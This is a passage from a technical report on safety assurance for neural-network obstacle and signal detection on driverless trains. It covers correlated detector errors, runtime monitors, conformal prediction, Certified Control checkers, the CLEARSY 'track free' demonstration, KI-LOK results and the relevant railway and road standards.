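| Obstacles or badly degraded images | 2 per 24 hours | Assumed |
| Independence of channels and modules | Complete | Assumed; the paper proposes a test but does not run it |
| Design faults in hardware and ordinary software | Negligible | Assumed, on condition that engineers develop both to SIL 4 |
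| Maximum speed | 120 km/h | No reliable published failure rates for camera-based detectors on faster trains |

Nobody measured these values on the proposed detector. Two encounters a day is a cautious assumption, more than 400 times the rate of one per 5,000 hours in the earlier examples. The speed limit restricts where the result applies, and Peleska and colleagues consider it infeasible at present to assure driverless high-speed passenger trains. The assumption of independence has the greatest effect on the result.

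To check it, Gleirscher and colleagues propose running both channels on the same images and using an explanation method to find the pixels that each relied on. A chi-squared test would then show whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. This may measure the wrong thing, because two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the person, so the test could reject a sound pair. Two channels that rely on different pixels, such as those showing the head and the legs, can still both fail when the whole scene is dark. A supplier would learn more by comparing which encounters each channel misses.

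Gleirscher and colleagues also point out that under EN 50129, redundancy counts as an argument only against random hardware failures. They therefore rely on another standard, UL 4600, to address the networks' systematic failures.

### Why separately built detectors fail together

If two detectors each miss a share p of obstacles, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same obstacle is:

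P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two detectors each miss an object with probability 0.01 and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss it with probability 0.0001. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 0.00109, about eleven times as high.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why the failures of two programs should be somewhat correlated even when separate teams write them without any contact. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly developed program fails on a particular input. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is then the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

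Suppose one in ten encounters with a person takes place in the dark, and each of two detectors misses 10% of people in the dark and nobody otherwise. Each detector then misses 1% of people overall. If their mistakes in the dark are independent, both miss the same person in 10% × 10% × 10% of encounters, or one in 1,000. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give one in 10,000.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs built by different methods. How often two such programs fail together depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. If the first detector fails only in darkness and the second only in heavy rain, they can fail together only when it is dark and raining heavily. If conditions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is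 the theoretical case for combining a camera with a laser scanner or radar instead of a second camera.

The next table shows how correlation affects a pair of detectors with a miss rate of 1%, and the six-channel freight design. The last column assumes that all pairs of the six channels are equally correlated and that scene difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice for describing a probability that varies.

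| Correlation | Both of two detectors miss | Compared with independence | Freight design, hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 times | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 11 times | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.25 | 1 in 390 | 26 times | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 | 60 times | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Under these assumptions, a correlation of about 0.035 is enough for the freight design's hazard rate to exceed its limit of 10⁻⁷. At a correlation of 0.1, the hazard rate is about 10,000 times the published result.

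### Errors that networks share

Measured error correlations between networks are much higher than 0.035. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports tests on pairs of small networks trained to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Giving the two networks different structures or different starting weights made hardly any difference.

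Rewarding the networks for making different mistakes brought the correlation below 0.3 for the letters, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Showing each network a digit from a different angle worked better, with a correlation of about 0.25. The networks were wrong on roughly 9% to 34% of the letters and photographs, so these figures may not carry over to a good railway detector. Still, they make it hard for a supplier to justify assuming independence without measuring it.

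Nagao and Machida compared object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n alone was wrong about 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. When they added four detectors of other types, all five were wrong about the same object in 4.4% of cases. If five detectors had YOLOv8n's error rate and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in 0.03% of cases. Giving YOLOv8n images from five cameras at slightly different positions helped less, leaving an error rate of 9.7%.

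The number of shared errors also depended on which detectors were paired. YOLOv8n and its close relative YOLOv5n shared errors on 15.6% of objects, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different structure, shared them on 7.8%. But more varied detectors also disagreed more often. All five detectors were right about only 62.8% of objects, and for about a third of objects some were right and others wrong. Stopping a train at every such disagreement would be impractical.

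### Cameras, laser scanners and radar

Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer weaknesses. A radar can still measure distance when low sun blinds the camera, but it may not be able to tell a person from a post, which would make it only a partial substitute. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. A railway supplier could list conditions such as fog, darkness and low sun, and check which sensors can still find a person at braking distance in each.

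Some faults affect all the sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives as examples software that freezes or delays sensor data before the vehicle combines it, and wrong calibration, which shifts positions while every sensor appears to work normally. If the mounting that holds a train's camera and laser scanner turns by 0.2 degrees, both will place a person 300 metres away about a metre to one side, and both may wrongly show that person standing clear of the track.

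The way the software combines the data can also undo the benefit. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of systems in which a single network used both camera and radar data. These systems still depended strongly on the camera, and deliberate changes to the camera images considerably worsened detection despite the radar. Such a network also has no separate camera and radar channels, so a supplier cannot multiply their miss rates and has to test the network as one detector.

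With separate channels, the supplier can set a target for each and test them individually. To support a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it could show with 97.5% confidence that each of two channels has a miss rate below 1%, which takes 367 encounters per channel. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this reduces the testing needed, but requires a documented analysis of whether the channels are independent.

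That analysis can cancel the saving, as Butler and Finelli argued for conventional software and Gottschalk and colleagues confirm for neural networks. In this example, the correlation would have to be no higher than about 0.01. Even if the true correlation were zero, the supplier would need some 27,000 encounters to show statistically that it was within this limit, compared with 30,000 for a direct test. A few hundred encounters can still be enough to reveal a high correlation, so it is worth measuring early.

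### Three kinds of monitor

A runtime monitor is software that checks a network in service and raises an alarm when the network's output may be wrong. The train can then slow down, stop or call a remote operator. Thomas and Conrad report that monitoring is one of five pillars of the safety argument in the safe.trAIn project. The other four are suitable processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, and testing.

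*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three kinds and tests one of each on a network that finds runways in images. An ODD monitor checks whether the vehicle is within its stated operating conditions; the one tested compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for images unlike the training data, in this case by measuring brightness, colour saturation, detail and the number of edges. The third kind checks the network's internal values or outputs for patterns that differ from those of correct detections.

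The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The table gives all results as shares of the full test set.

| Monitor | Errors that remained undetected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Each monitor caught errors that the others missed, but the combined system still let half the errors through and rejected almost two in five of the network's correct results. On moderately blurred images, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that the combined system is not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

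### Unfamiliar images and missed people

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an input is. One common method stores the network's internal values for the training images and measures how far a new image's values lie from the nearest stored ones. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar image, but the network may handle that image well and fail on a familiar one.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether such scores predict missed people, using the detector YOLOv8l on 2,693 everyday photographs. It measured AUROC, the chance that an image with a missed person receives a higher alarm score than one in which the detector found everyone. Guessing gives 50%.

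| Monitor | Everyday photographs | Six unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Three out-of-distribution scores | 52.5–54.3% | 52.4–68.9% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's failures | 92.9% | 80.3% |

On ordinary photographs, the out-of-distribution scores were hardly better than guessing. The trained monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and learned from examples in which the detector missed someone. When the monitor's threshold was set to give false alarms on 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

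A false-alarm rate of 5% per image is too high for a train, because at ten images per second it would mean an alarm every two seconds on average. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Cheng (2022), in *Selected Challenges in ML Safety for Railway*, says that setting such thresholds according to the risk society accepts is an unsolved research question.

Using several successive frames can help. *TRIM* (2026) follows a laser-scanner detector's internal values over time and predicts missed objects better than an otherwise matched monitor that uses single frames. This is particularly useful for missed people, because the detector's output gives no sign that it has missed someone.

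When a detection raised an alarm because it looked unfamiliar, SMIRK discarded it, and so missed the construction worker in many images. A train should instead keep the detection and slow down.

*RailVQA* (2026) describes a different response, switching to a second learned model. A detector reported no objects in 20 frames although a bicycle was lying across the rails. The software marked the detector as unreliable and passed the images to a large model that handles both pictures and text, which identified the bicycle. This is a single demonstration. On an open line the track is nearly always empty, so a rule that treats every "no objects" report as unreliable would run the second model most of the time.

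### Ensembles and uncertainty

A network's own confidence score is a poor guide to its errors, because the score can be high when the network is wrong. Engineers can get a second estimate of uncertainty from an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task, by measuring how much their outputs differ. If five networks score the presence of a person on the track at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the spread is a good reason to slow down, even though the average is only 0.52. If all five give 0.02, the ensemble indicates a clear track with high certainty, even if someone is there.

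Gottschalk and colleagues showed experimentally why the second case is a concern. They sorted images by how uncertain two networks were and measured the correlation between the networks' errors in each group. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 for the most uncertain eighth of the images, but 0.99 or higher for the most certain eighth, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. An ensemble therefore helps more with doubtful images than with confident mistakes.

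### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a range with a statistical guarantee. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies it to railway signals, where the range is an enlarged box around the signal. If X is a new image, Y the true box and C(X) the enlarged one, the guarantee is:

P(Y lies within C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

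To get a 90% guarantee, engineers set α to 0.1 and collect, say, 99 images that they did not use for training. For each image, they measure how many pixels they would have to add to the predicted box to enclose the whole signal. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. If that is 12 pixels, the software adds 12 pixels to each side of every new box. The guarantee does not depend on how the network works, but it requires new images to come from the same conditions as the 99.

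In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), the original boxes enclosed the whole signal in only 10.6% of cases. Adding a fixed margin to each box raised this to 92.1%, and adding a margin proportional to the box's size raised it to 89.4%, both close to the 90% target. Enclosing the whole signal is useful if another program has to read its colour from inside the box.

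The guarantee is an average, so if nine in ten signals appear by day, coverage could be 95% by day and 45% at night and still average 90%. The coverage figures also include only signals that the detector found. If it finds 80% of signals and the enlarged boxes enclose 90% of those, the software has a usable box for 72% of all signals. For obstacles, this second limitation matters more than the first, because enlarging boxes does not help when the detector misses a person.

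### Checks against maps and position

A train has an advantage over a car because it can only be on a known track. Thomas and Conrad list maps, satellite positioning and odometry (distance measured from wheel rotation) as sources for plausibility checks. If the map shows a signal 300 metres ahead and the network finds none, either the network has missed it or the map or position is wrong. Any of these errors is a reason for the train to slow down.

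Unlike most monitors, such a check can detect a miss directly. Signals, masts and bridges along the line allow the detector to be tested continuously. If fog or a dirty lens stops the detector from finding masts beyond 150 metres, the train can slow down until it can stop within that distance. But a mast is taller than a person and always in the same place, so a detector that finds every mast may still miss someone lying between the rails. The check cannot catch that miss because the person is not on the map.

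The map has to be accurate. In Schäfer and Cichon's simulation, a sparse map caused errors in the locomotive's perception. Satellite positioning can also fail in tunnels and cuttings, where the train may have to estimate its position from wheel rotation alone, which becomes inaccurate when the wheels slip.

### Evidence for the monitor

A monitor based on maps and fixed limits on speed or position uses rules that an engineer can read, trace and test with ordinary methods. A learned monitor is a black box like the network it checks, and its training data can also have gaps.

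*EvoEye* (2026), a learned monitor for self-driving cars, shows how large such gaps can be. With the target false-alarm rate set at 5%, its F1 score was 34.4% in one driving scenario and 71.5% in another. The F1 score combines the share of dangerous situations the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Both scores were measured after extra training on the monitor's weak points. In one case, the retrained monitor warned of a collision about five seconds in advance, while the earlier version gave no warning.

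A supplier that wants credit for a monitor has to test it on the detector's actual misses. If the detector misses 1% of people and the monitor catches half of those, 0.5% remain undetected. But at that miss rate, collecting 100 misses takes about 10,000 encounters. Artificially difficult images produce misses faster, but those misses may be easier for the monitor to catch than the ones that occur in service. Retraining the detector changes what it misses, so the supplier has to test the monitor again.

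A monitor that uses the detector's internal values may also fail on the same inputs as the detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines this problem in vehicles that pair a learned layer with a verifiable safety layer. Once the safety layer uses information from the learned layer, it can no longer be assumed to be free of faults. The original safety guarantee still holds if the information comes from an independent function that the vehicle already depends on, such as lane detection, but not if it comes from the detector that the safety layer is supposed to check.

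## Checking the network's answer with conventional software

A safety controller checks each answer a neural network gives, whereas most runtime monitors estimate whether the network is likely to be wrong. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check in seconds that 89 × 97 gives that result, without knowing how the numbers were found. In the same way, a train can use a neural network to find an answer and a much simpler program to check it, and act only on answers that pass. Engineers can write the checking program without machine learning and develop it to a SIL.

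### Certified Control

The Boeing 777 has a complex main flight controller and a second safety controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. In a self-driving car, perception is harder than control, so a second controller would also have to work out what is on the road. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* (2021) that this would defeat the purpose of having a second controller. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary and still prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions.

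Snow shows why these aims conflict. A laser scanner receives reflections from snowflakes as well as obstacles. If the monitor brakes whenever a small share of the reflections come from close by, it will stop for snow on an empty road. If it waits for a large share, the car may hit a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from obstacles is probably too complicated to verify.

Jackson and colleagues therefore leave the filtering to the main software, which may contain neural networks. The main software gives the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation such as the position of the lane lines. In the full design, the sensor cryptographically signs each reading, so the main software can select readings but not forge them.

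The certificate justifies driving on only if it contains rows of laser points that cover the cross-section of the lane. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large. Each reflection is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam before that point. If no gap in a row is wider than δ, any object wider than δ must block at least one beam in that row. An object taller and wider than the gaps would therefore produce a point that is too close, and the monitor would reject the certificate.

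The main software cannot bypass the monitor's check by leaving points out. In tests with a one-tenth-scale car, Jackson and colleagues used confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When they made the main software discard the cables as snow, the missing points left a gap and the monitor rejected the certificate. With confetti alone, enough points remained, so the car could continue.

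The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the certificate has 2,162, though it uses no machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand. For rows of fewer than 100 points, they also used an automatic solver to check the argument about gaps.

The paper's stated limit on obstacle height nevertheless seems slightly too low. The limit is the spacing between rows plus the distance by which a point may deviate from its row, but points in neighbouring rows can deviate in opposite directions. With rows 10 cm apart and a permitted deviation of 2 cm, the limit is 12 cm, yet an object 13 cm tall could fit between two points. The code meets its specification, but the specification does not quite guarantee what the paper claims about the road. A supplier could easily fix this by adding the deviation twice.

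The distances on a railway are a bigger problem. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, derived strict limits on what an existing laser-scanner algorithm, which uses no neural network, can detect. As *Synergistic Simplex* explains, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. If k is 0.004 and b is 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers a person who is 0.3 metres high when lying down only up to 25 metres away. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² would have to travel at about 25 km/h or less to stop in that distance.

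Checking an answer is also not always easier than finding it. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two diagrams of points and lines that may have the same structure. If they do, a program can prove it by showing which points correspond, but if they do not, a checker seems to have to try every possible match. "No obstacle" is also a negative answer. Software can check it with a laser scanner because each beam gives evidence of empty space, but a camera pixel gives no such evidence by itself.

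### The "track free" demonstration

The International Union of Railways (UIC) has tried the idea on trains using only cameras. CLEARSY, a company that designs railway safety systems, joined the UIC in a three-year project on new ways to demonstrate safety (CLEARSY, 2022). *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), presented at a high-speed rail congress in Beijing in July 2025, describes a proof of concept that finds how far ahead the track is clear.

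1. A front camera takes an image, and a U-Net, a type of network that labels the parts of an image, proposes a path along the rails.
2. The safety controller takes an image from a second front camera and looks for edges where the network has placed the left and right rails. It does not search the rest of the image.
3. It checks that the two lines could be rails 1,435 mm apart (the standard gauge), that they stay parallel even in curves, and that the curves and slopes are within the permitted limits.
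4. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and passes it to the train. If it finds no valid path, it reports a distance of zero.

The controller can be simple because it does not have to find the track. If the network proposes a path through a field, the controller will reject it because there should be no rails along it. If the controller's checks are sufficient, a poor network should therefore cause unnecessary stops rather than collisions.

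CLEARSY trained the network from scratch with ten passes over 650 images from a train simulation game, each paired with the correct path. The network reached about 90% accuracy. Henon does not explain how the team measured this, which matters because accuracy per pixel can be misleading. If the path covers a tenth of each image, a network that never finds any path still labels 90% of the pixels correctly.

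The main safety property is that the reported distance is always shorter than the true free distance, so that the train can stop before the first obstacle. To establish it, Henon requires that an accepted path is free track, that the distance formulas are correct, that the program implements them correctly and that the computer runs the program correctly. Conventional railway engineering can establish the last three. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes developing the controller with the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and prove that the program meets it, and running it on a safety-grade computer. These proofs cannot establish that an accepted path is free, because that depends on what can appear in front of a train.

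### Can anything else look like free track?

Henon claims that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train. This is doubtful because someone can be on the track without hiding either rail. For an object in the middle of the track and a camera directly above the centre line, the width needed to hide a rail is:

width = 1.435 m × (1 − height of that part of the object / height of the camera)

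With a camera 2.5 metres above the rails, a person lying lengthwise between them, 0.3 metres high, would have to be about 1.26 metres wide to hide a rail. A standing adult would not hide one either, because they would have to be 0.63 metres wide at a shoulder height of 1.4 metres. If the camera were half a metre to one side, the standing person could hide part of a rail, but the person lying down could not.

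If the network does not end its path at the person, the controller will find two good rails and accept the path. Safety then depends on the network, which the design was meant to avoid. Someone lying across the rails is easier to detect because they interrupt both lines, but only if the controller does not classify the interruption as a shadow or dirt.

The space a train needs is also wider than the space between the rails. A train 3 metres wide extends almost 80 cm beyond each rail, so it could hit a lorry that has stopped just short of the track at a level crossing. Neither the lorry nor a branch hanging at windscreen height would hide the rails, so the controller would accept the path in both cases.

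People can also step onto the track after the controller has accepted the path. At 160 km/h, a train takes about 22 seconds to cover 990 metres, so a reported distance that was correct when the camera took the image may be wrong long before the train gets there. A check of the rails cannot identify a child running towards them, so the train needs another function to detect people beside the track.

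A neighbouring track can also pass the check because its rails have the same spacing. Henon mentions that multiple tracks require further details but does not give them. A supplier would have to show that the controller checks the track the train will take, which depends on how any points ahead are set.

False rails are less likely, but Jackson and colleagues found a similar weakness in a lane-line monitor that also checks for edges, parallel lines and correct spacing. They laid one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, and the two looked like a normal lane to the camera. They had to add laser-scanner points to show that one line was not on the ground. This also required software to find the ground, and they considered that software too complex to verify easily.

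### Camera faults and distance errors

Henon argues that the network's path will match the second camera's image only if both cameras work correctly. The comparison should therefore catch a single camera that has moved or frozen. Fog or low sun may affect both cameras, but if they hide the rails, the controller will reject the path and the train will stop.

A delay that affects both cameras is more dangerous. If both images are two seconds old, they can match perfectly, but the reported distance would be too long by the 89 metres that a train at 160 km/h has since travelled. Jackson and colleagues dealt with this in a lane-line test by adding signed timestamps. Their monitor rejected images more than 0.8 seconds old and ordered a stop if no certificate arrived for 0.8 seconds. A train would need a similar limit and would have to subtract the distance it could travel in that time.

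Small measurement errors also matter more as distance increases. A simple camera model gives the distance to a pair of rails as:

distance = focal length in pixels × 1.435 m / spacing of the rails in pixels

The table applies this formula to a camera with a 30-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, which together give a focal length of about 3,583 pixels.

| True distance | Spacing of the rails | Calculated distance if the measured spacing is one pixel too small |
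|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 51.4 pixels | 102 m |
| 300 m | 17.1 pixels | 319 m |
| 500 m | 10.3 pixels | 554 m |
| 990 m | 5.2 pixels | 1,226 m |

The controller must subtract a margin for such errors to keep the reported distance below the true one. At 990 metres, that margin would take away much of the distance it could report. A longer lens would help, and Henon concedes that the lack of zoom makes the system inaccurate at long range. He also calls the training set somewhat small and unbalanced. He describes the demonstration as a proof of concept, not a product, and says a real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

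Henon does not report how often the controller rejects correct paths, although this rate determines whether a railway could use it. At ten images per second, a rejection rate of 1% would produce a false stop request every ten seconds on average. If rejections were independent, braking only after three in a row would lengthen the interval to about 28 hours. However, snow covering one rail would cause a rejection in every image.

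The demonstration supports only the claim that the controller can confirm visible rails with the right geometry. CLEARSY describes the result in stronger terms. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes that safety relies solely on the controller, and *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) presents the work as successful detection of obstacle-free track. Lecomte is more cautious, describing the work as ongoing and leaving the full certification process for later.

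A more direct check would examine the whole space the train is about to occupy, for example with laser points between and beside the rails. CLEARSY (2026) takes a similar approach in its system for ECOTRAIN, a light rail shuttle. Radar scans a section of track, and the system compares the scan with a reference radar image to decide whether the section is free. Trains receive this decision before they reach the section. The rails do not have to be visible, but the system needs a reference image for every section it covers.

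### KI-LOK's check of shunting signs

In the German research project KI-LOK, Roßbach and Leuschel applied Certified Control to a task with a clearer specification, classifying three shunting signs (*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, 2023). Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to proceed. All three signs contain a similar pair of shapes and differ mainly in the angle of those shapes.

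A YOLOv8 network finds a sign and produces a certificate containing the original image, the sign's type and a box around the sign. The checker crops the image to the box, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines inside. It looks for two separate shapes of suitable size whose areas and angles differ by no more than about 20%. Their angle must also be within 18 degrees of the angle expected for that type of sign, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

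Few public railway images contain these signs, so Roßbach and Leuschel pasted altered copies of a small number of sign images into pictures taken from trains. This gave them 28,283 test images with 43,638 signs. They tested three sizes of network.

| Network | False detections, alone | False detections, with checker | Correct detections rejected | Signs found, alone | Signs found, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
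| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 14.9% | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 14.8% | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 10.0% | 52% | 47% |

The checker removed almost every false detection, which is good evidence that simple geometric rules can catch a network's mistakes, and it took only about 0.7 milliseconds per certificate. But all the test signs came from a few originals, so the rules may work less well on dirty, bent or partly hidden signs. The checker also cannot recover signs that the network missed, which were 39% to 48% of the total.

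Whether a wrong rejection is safe depends on the sign. If the checker rejects a correctly identified Sh1, the train waits unnecessarily. If it rejects a correctly identified Sh0 and the software treats the sign as absent, the train may pass a stop signal. The published rules may be particularly strict for Sh0 because they compare the two angles as a percentage. Angles of 1 and 2 degrees differ by 100% and fail the check, although both are close to the expected zero.

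### Rejected stop signals in a simulated yard

KI-LOK's next study measured how such rejections affect a train. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* connects the network and the checker to a formal B model of a shunting yard. The model describes the positions of the train and obstacles, the signals and points, and the rules for moving. The researchers had already proved that the steering rules were safe if perception was perfect. In this study, they used a real network's answers instead.

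At each step, the simulator picks a real image that matches the train's position and the state of the signal, and the network processes it. The simulator then either moves the train (75% probability) or changes something in the yard, such as a signal (25%). A run ends when a dangerous situation occurs or the train can go no further.

The researchers also tested a safety shield, a set of rules that prevents unsafe movements. It ignores detections where a map shows no signal, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where the map shows one. They ran 500 simulations for each combination.

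| Safety shield | Signals the checker examines | Distance travelled, in model units | Runs without a dangerous situation | Correct detections used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 6.4 | 100% | – |
| No | All except stop signals | 6.1 | 100% | – |
| No | All | 221.2 | 63.2% | 2,335 |
| Yes | None | 247.8 | 82.8% | 9,155 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% | 8,929 |
| Yes | All | 216.8 | 63.0% | 2,094 |

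The two perfect safety scores have no practical value because the train stopped for a false stop signal before it reached a real one. When the checker examined every signal, it eliminated false detections but also rejected many correct ones. Adding it to the shield reduced the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%.

The researchers found the cause by examining individual runs. In some, the network correctly detected a proceed signal, which then changed back to stop. The shield no longer applied because the train had already detected that signal, so when the checker rejected the new stop signal, nothing prevented the train from passing it.

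Exempting stop signals from the check avoided most of this harm. The difference between 82.8% and 80.4% could be due to chance in samples of 500. But even with the exemption, the check did not make the train measurably safer than the shield alone, which still allowed a dangerous situation in about one run in six. These results come from one imperfect network and images sampled from videos, so they do not predict accident rates on a real railway.

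The simulation suggests that the controller should require evidence before it lets a train proceed, and that a rejection should make the train slow down or stop. The "track free" controller follows this rule by reporting a distance of zero. KI-LOK's checker breaks the rule when it removes a stop signal and leaves the train with permission to continue.

### Safety bags under EN 50716

EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway applications* standard for software, recommends a related technique called a safety bag. This is an external monitor on an independent computer, written to a different specification from the main software. It only has to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, not that they are correct. If the main computer is about to do something dangerous, one of the two computers has to return the system to a safe state.

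The safety bag is rated only R (recommended) from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and no approved combination of architecture techniques includes it. A supplier can develop the controller's software with an approved combination, but it still has to persuade the assessor that the controller makes the network acceptable.

This approach is attractive because the standard advises against machine learning only at SIL 1 and above. A supplier could try to assign the safety requirement to the controller and keep the network at basic integrity. The supplier would then have to show that the controller catches every dangerous network error. The "track free" design does not yet do this, because its controller may accept a path that runs past a person between the rails.

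It also depends more on the main software than an ordinary safety bag does. The controller has its own camera but checks only where the network has drawn a path. This keeps the program small but prevents it from detecting anything elsewhere in the image.

The French safety authority, EPSF, would still want to examine the network's role. Its *Artificial intelligence* (2023) treats a network as directly involved in safety if a conventional program relies on its information to make a safety decision without a person checking it. Proving that the controller's code is correct would therefore be only part of demonstrating that the whole system is safe.

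Improving the network can make the whole system less safe. Suppose that in 10,000 staged encounters, the network draws a path past a person 100 times. In 90 of those cases the person hides a rail and the controller rejects the path, so the system misses 10 people. After retraining, the network makes only 20 such errors, but in 15 of them both rails are visible and the controller accepts the path. The network now makes one-fifth as many errors, but the system misses 15 people instead of 10. A supplier therefore has to test the network and controller together.

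## What road, aviation and cross-industry standards require

No railway standard yet explains how to train a neural network or judge its performance, even when a supplier pairs the network with a safety controller. Car makers and aircraft manufacturers have the same problem, but their standards bodies have written more about it. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt this material to their own safety culture in the coming years. As of December 2026, much of it is still in draft, and none of it specifies an acceptable miss rate for an obstacle detector.

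### Three road standards and one missed pedestrian

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking hits a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, and the recording shows that the detector never reported anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has three documents that could apply, depending on the cause.

ISO 26262, the road industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could prevent it. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard would cover a loose camera cable or a programming mistake that cuts off the edge of the image. But according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety —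 Part 10*, it does not address a system's "nominal performance", so it does not cover a detector that works as designed and still misses people.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with detectors that work as designed but are not good enough. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the specification or in the system's performance. The specification is insufficient if it covers only daylight but drivers can use the system at dusk. Performance is insufficient if the specification includes dusk but the camera cannot distinguish a dark coat from the road. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such a failure, in this case low light and dark clothing. They can then fit a better camera, switch the system off in poor light or show by testing that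 the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to the AI elements inside the vehicle, such as the trained network. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in these elements, so it overlaps with both of the other documents. If the training images contained too few people in dark coats, the developers would set a requirement for such scenes, collect more images, retrain and retest the network, and add the results to their safety argument.

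| Why the detector missed the pedestrian | Which document applies |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changed one of the network's weights | ISO 26262, and PAS 8800 for the effect on the network |
| The specification left out dusk | ISO 21448 |
| The camera could not separate the coat from the road | ISO 21448 |
| The training images had too few dark coats | ISO 21448 for the car, PAS 8800 for the network and its data |

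PAS 8800 leaves the developer to decide which safety-related properties matter, how to measure them and what result is good enough. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. "Robust in low light" becomes a testable requirement only when the developer has chosen a range of light levels, a distance and a miss rate. One developer could choose a miss rate of 1% and another 0.01%, and each would have to justify its figure without help from PAS 8800. In June 2026, ISO's working group on AI in road vehicles began a report on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and another on applying PAS 8800 to particular uses, so car makers may eventually have common measures.

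All three documents are under revision. ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which it can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It decided in February 2026 to revise the document, and on 7 October 2026 it registered projects for two full standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods, including machine learning.

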